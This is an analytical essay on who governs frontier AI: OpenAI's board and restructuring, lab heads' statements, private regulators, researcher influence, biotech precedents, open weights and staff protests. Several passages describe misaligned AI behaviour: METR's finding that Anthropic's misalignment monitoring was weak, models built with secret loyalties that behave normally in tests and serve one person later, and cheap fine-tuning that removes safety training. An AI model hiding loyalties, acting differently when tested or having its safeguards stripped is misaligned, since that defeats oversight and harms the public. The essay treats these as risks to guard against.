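### Who can overrule OpenAI's management

"Firms" might mean directors, managers, investors or staff, and OpenAI has been a test of which group prevails. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept legal control after OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019. In June 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important.

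OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

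Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman. The board failed to remove him because the staff could move to Microsoft, which had the computing power they needed for their work. That would have left the directors with little to control.

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated mission against profit. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Formally, the foundation still controls the company because it appoints the directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation's board can also halt a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have some leverage too, because they obtained safety commitments as a condition of letting the restructuring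 proceed. But almost all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so the foundation is unlikely to overrule the company. The board's failed attempt to remove Altman, a popular chief executive, in 2023 would also discourage directors from trying again.

### What the heads of the laboratories say

None of the three leading chief executives has argued that companies should govern AI alone. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. The later position fits OpenAI's commercial interest in releasing products, though in June 2026 the company limited a release at the government's request.

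Amodei said in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Three months later he refused to let the Pentagon set the terms. That refusal is consistent with his June 2026 position, since a power to block a dangerous model is different from a power to demand one for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's record on limiting itself fits his stated concern less well. In February 2026 the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards.

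In October 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed starting with an international scientific panel on AI, like the one on climate change, and said an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency might be added one day. In February 2025 he co-signed the announcement in which Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Nobody has created the inspectorate, so supporting it has not yet required Google to give anything up.

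### Can firms judge their own models?

As long as outside inspection is weak, judgments of risk depend largely on the firms' own assessments. METR, an independent evaluator, examined one in October 2026 in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

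That is a poor basis for self-government, because a reassurance that depends on models' limited ability stops holding as they become more capable. Some staff seem to think it already has. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. At present, the decision whether to act on such warnings is largely the companies' own.

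### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a compromise. They argue that governments have democratic authority but lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Under their scheme, the government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would audit the results and could revoke a regulator's licence.

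The main objection is that companies would be paying their own regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave high ratings to bad securities. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to punish a lax regulator, which could work for car accidents because they happen often enough to reveal one. A regulator that was careless about a rare catastrophe might have a perfect record until the catastrophe happened. The government would also need enough expertise to oversee the regulators, which it lacked in the first place.

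The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would use independent verifiers but omits the other half of the design, in which the government sets the outcomes. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given companies some protection from lawsuits if they volunteered for certification by approved private bodies, but it stalled in committee.

### Rule by a few insiders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raise a different worry about both firms and governments. They argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. If AI systems could do that work, would-be dictators would no longer need these people's cooperation.

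The leader of a company or a government might openly order AI systems to obey only him. He might also have engineers build in a secret loyalty, so that a model behaves normally in tests but serves him later. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps to build. Or he might keep the best systems within his own group, which could use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than its opponents.

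The scenario requires AI much better than humans at these tasks, and a company's leaders would still have no army. Competing laboratories with similar models could also expose or resist an attempted coup. But a president already commands an army, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as chief executives. They recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. Axios found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This might keep outsiders from misusing the models, but it would also give a few insiders the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

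## The case that researchers will hold influence

Governments and companies depend on a small number of people who know how to build and test advanced AI. A company that loses its best researchers cannot quickly replace them, so it has a reason to listen when they threaten to refuse a project or leave. Researchers are also often the first to see that a model is dangerous, and much of the public trusts scientists more than executives or politicians.

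Researchers can turn these advantages into influence by protesting inside the firms that employ them, agreeing on rules for their own profession, or publishing their work so that nobody can monopolise it. Leung's case study of biotechnology, which is mainly about professional rules, is the most encouraging of her three for scientists, at least at the start.

### How biologists regulated themselves

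In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In 1973 they asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and in 1974 leading scientists called for a voluntary pause in the research. The pause held until February 1975, when researchers met at Asilomar in California, agreed on containment rules for the riskier experiments, and resumed their research.

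The researchers were partly protecting themselves. According to Leung, they doubted that the government could make sensible rules, and they hoped their own guidelines would keep Congress from legislating. They left biological weapons and the wider ethics of the technology off the agenda. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines for the work it paid for. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1978, and none passed, partly because researchers lobbied against them. Some researchers withdrew their earlier warnings, saying they had overstated the risks. They may have been right, but they also had an interest in avoiding regulation.

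Meanwhile the research was moving into firms. Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, co-founded Genentech in 1976. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium, and Congress let universities patent discoveries made with federal money. By the late 1980s, 31% of MIT's biology faculty had ties to industry. In a 1990s survey, 56% of biotechnology companies said that university research they supported had produced information that stayed confidential. Still, Leung found little evidence that patents slowed research, because universities licensed generously and firms seldom sued academics.

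The state became much more intrusive after somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and two senators in 2001, killing five people. The FBI later blamed a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory. New laws restricted who could handle listed pathogens and made laboratories register. A survey of 20 institutions in 2003 and 2004 found 138 government attempts to restrict publication or foreigners' participation. Foreign applications to American graduate programmes in the life sciences fell by 24% from 2003 to 2004, at least partly because of the new restrictions.

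Officials had less success in stopping publication. In 2002 they dropped a plan to make researchers seek Pentagon approval before publishing unclassified, military-sponsored work. In 2005 the journal *Science* published a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus without the changes to the paper that a federal advisory board had recommended. Its editor said officials could not block a paper merely because they considered it sensitive. The same board opposed publishing two papers on bird flu in 2011, then accepted revised versions a few months later.

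The biologists' pause worked under conditions that AI scientists do not have. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the work had little commercial value yet, and a public funder could make the rules a condition of its grants. Even in biology, privately funded work can fall outside the rules. When the company Tonix synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, federal review rules did not apply, partly because the company had paid for the work.

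Almost all frontier AI research falls into that gap. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI scientists, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading laboratory stopped. Academic scientists do advise governments, most visibly through the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations. Researchers who want to restrain AI now need companies to agree or a government to compel them.

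### Publishing the weights

Biologists also used publication to keep knowledge out of private control. In the late 1990s the company Celera planned to sell access to the human genome and patent genes of interest. Scientists in the publicly funded Human Genome Project had already agreed to release their data for free, and in June 2000 the two groups announced their first drafts together. Because researchers could download the public data for free, Celera was unlikely to be able to charge for the same information for long.

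Similarly, after a developer releases an open-weight AI model, it cannot cut users off, and a government cannot force it to the way the Commerce Department did with Fable. Users can also study and retrain the model, although limits on chips still affect who can run the largest models.

Supporters of open-source AI see it as a safeguard against corporate and state power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that it would ensure "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Many researchers signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which says that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous".

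Accelerationists go further, because they consider faster technical progress a moral good and regulation a threat to it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that open-source AI should be free to "proliferate and compete with both big AI companies and startups".

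The main safety objection is that a release is irreversible and users can remove the safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained Meta's models to comply with harmful requests for less than $200 each. Outside scrutiny would reveal such a weakness, but the developer could not then fix the copies people already had. Most users of ordinary open-source software want the repaired version, but somebody planning an attack with an AI model would keep the old one.

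The objection gets stronger as open models improve. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Open models are further behind the leading laboratories' unreleased models. By these estimates, a company or government that withholds a dangerous ability from the public may have only a few months before an open model offers it.

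Open release gives researchers less power than its supporters suggest. Academics benefit from studying models they could never afford to train, but companies built Kimi and Ergo and decided to publish them. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

### Protest at Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Researchers won their best-known victory in 2018, with the campaign against Project Maven. That April, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees reportedly resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following year. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025.

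Amazon and Microsoft kept their disputed government contracts despite similar protests. Contract size does not explain why Google gave way, because Microsoft's contract with the immigration authorities was also small. Google may have had more to fear from losing AI specialists, but many of the people who signed its letter were ordinary engineers. Leung's view that Maven was an anomaly was reasonable on this evidence.

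Later protests over military work mostly support her argument. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after months of staff protests. But it acted after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians, and it had already fired several protesters.

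### Staff pressure in 2026

The most sought-after AI researchers are in a much stronger position than those employees were. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies competing for them offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep such people.

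The clearest example of staff helping to change a decision in 2026 involved political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal messages. In June Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

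Brockman himself said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The group also had $50 million from Andreessen's venture capital firm, so staff had not left it without money to campaign. In July some OpenAI employees pledged more than $200,000 to a rival, the Guardrails Alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, describe OpenAI's workers as siding politically with the company's direct competitor.

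Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. The evidence for the staff's influence is weaker here, because OpenAI told Curi that its positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology, and executives had another reason to change course once some regulation looked inevitable. But a source close to the Trump administration thought the influence was real, and complained to her that researchers had "neutered" the company.

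The largest staff letter of the year, signed in July by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, made a more ambitious request. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories. Sam Altman had said the day before that it might be necessary to pace AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. Because so many senior people signed and their employers agreed, the letter was closer to an industry asking the state for a slowdown that no company wants to undertake alone than to a staff revolt. No binding measure to slow development has followed.

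Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew even more attention. He had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts within two days. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options, which makes a selfish motive less likely.

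Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but the blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

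Speaking out remains risky for people who stay. On October 1 OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. It also requires an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. This protection does not extend to other staff or to posts on social media, so Coxon would probably have fallen outside it on both counts. A protected report also does not oblige a company to stop what it is doing.

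### Whom the public trusts

Polling suggests that Americans would welcome more influence for university researchers. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, asked 2,000 adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's best interests. University researchers ranked highest, with 50% of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them. The US military had 49%, even though Google decided that month not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI program.

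More recent surveys show distrust of both the state and firms. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025) asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Independent experts were the most popular choice, at 72%, well ahead of the government and the companies themselves.

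This trust makes people willing to listen to scientists, but it does not give scientists control over a model. It goes mostly to university researchers and independent experts, who cannot halt a company's project by resigning. Some employees might be able to, but they work for companies that most people distrust. Public trust would give scientists power mainly if lawmakers granted independent researchers the right to inspect models and block their release.

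### When models do the research

Researchers' leverage inside firms depends on the firms being unable to do the work without them, and that is becoming less true. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, from the company's securities filing, that daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

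Neither figure measures how many employees Anthropic could do without. Code is only part of research, and the 26% figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But the trend could weaken employees' threats to quit. OpenAI's staff were able to bring back Altman in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. A company whose models led most of its research could lose many of its employees and keep going.

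The remaining researchers might become more powerful. Somebody has to choose what the systems work on, check the results and notice when a model is misbehaving. If a few dozen people did this for an entire laboratory, each of them could delay far more work than a single researcher can today, and they would be the first to see evidence of danger. However, a company could choose such a small group for its loyalty, pay it very well and hand more of the checking to other models. The researchers' leverage would last only while the company was unwilling to trust its systems without human review.

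Leung's third prediction, that AI researchers would lose influence, has largely come true for those in universities. They cannot train frontier models, and companies can ignore their calls for restraint. The prediction has not yet come true for elite company staff, who have more bargaining power than in 2018 and whose employers' political positions have moved towards theirs. But there is no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which these staff forced a company to stop training a model.

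She thought researchers' position might weaken as more people trained in AI, laboratories became more commercial, or the state imposed tighter restrictions. Automation could weaken it sooner than any of these, so she was probably right about company staff losing influence but wrong about when.
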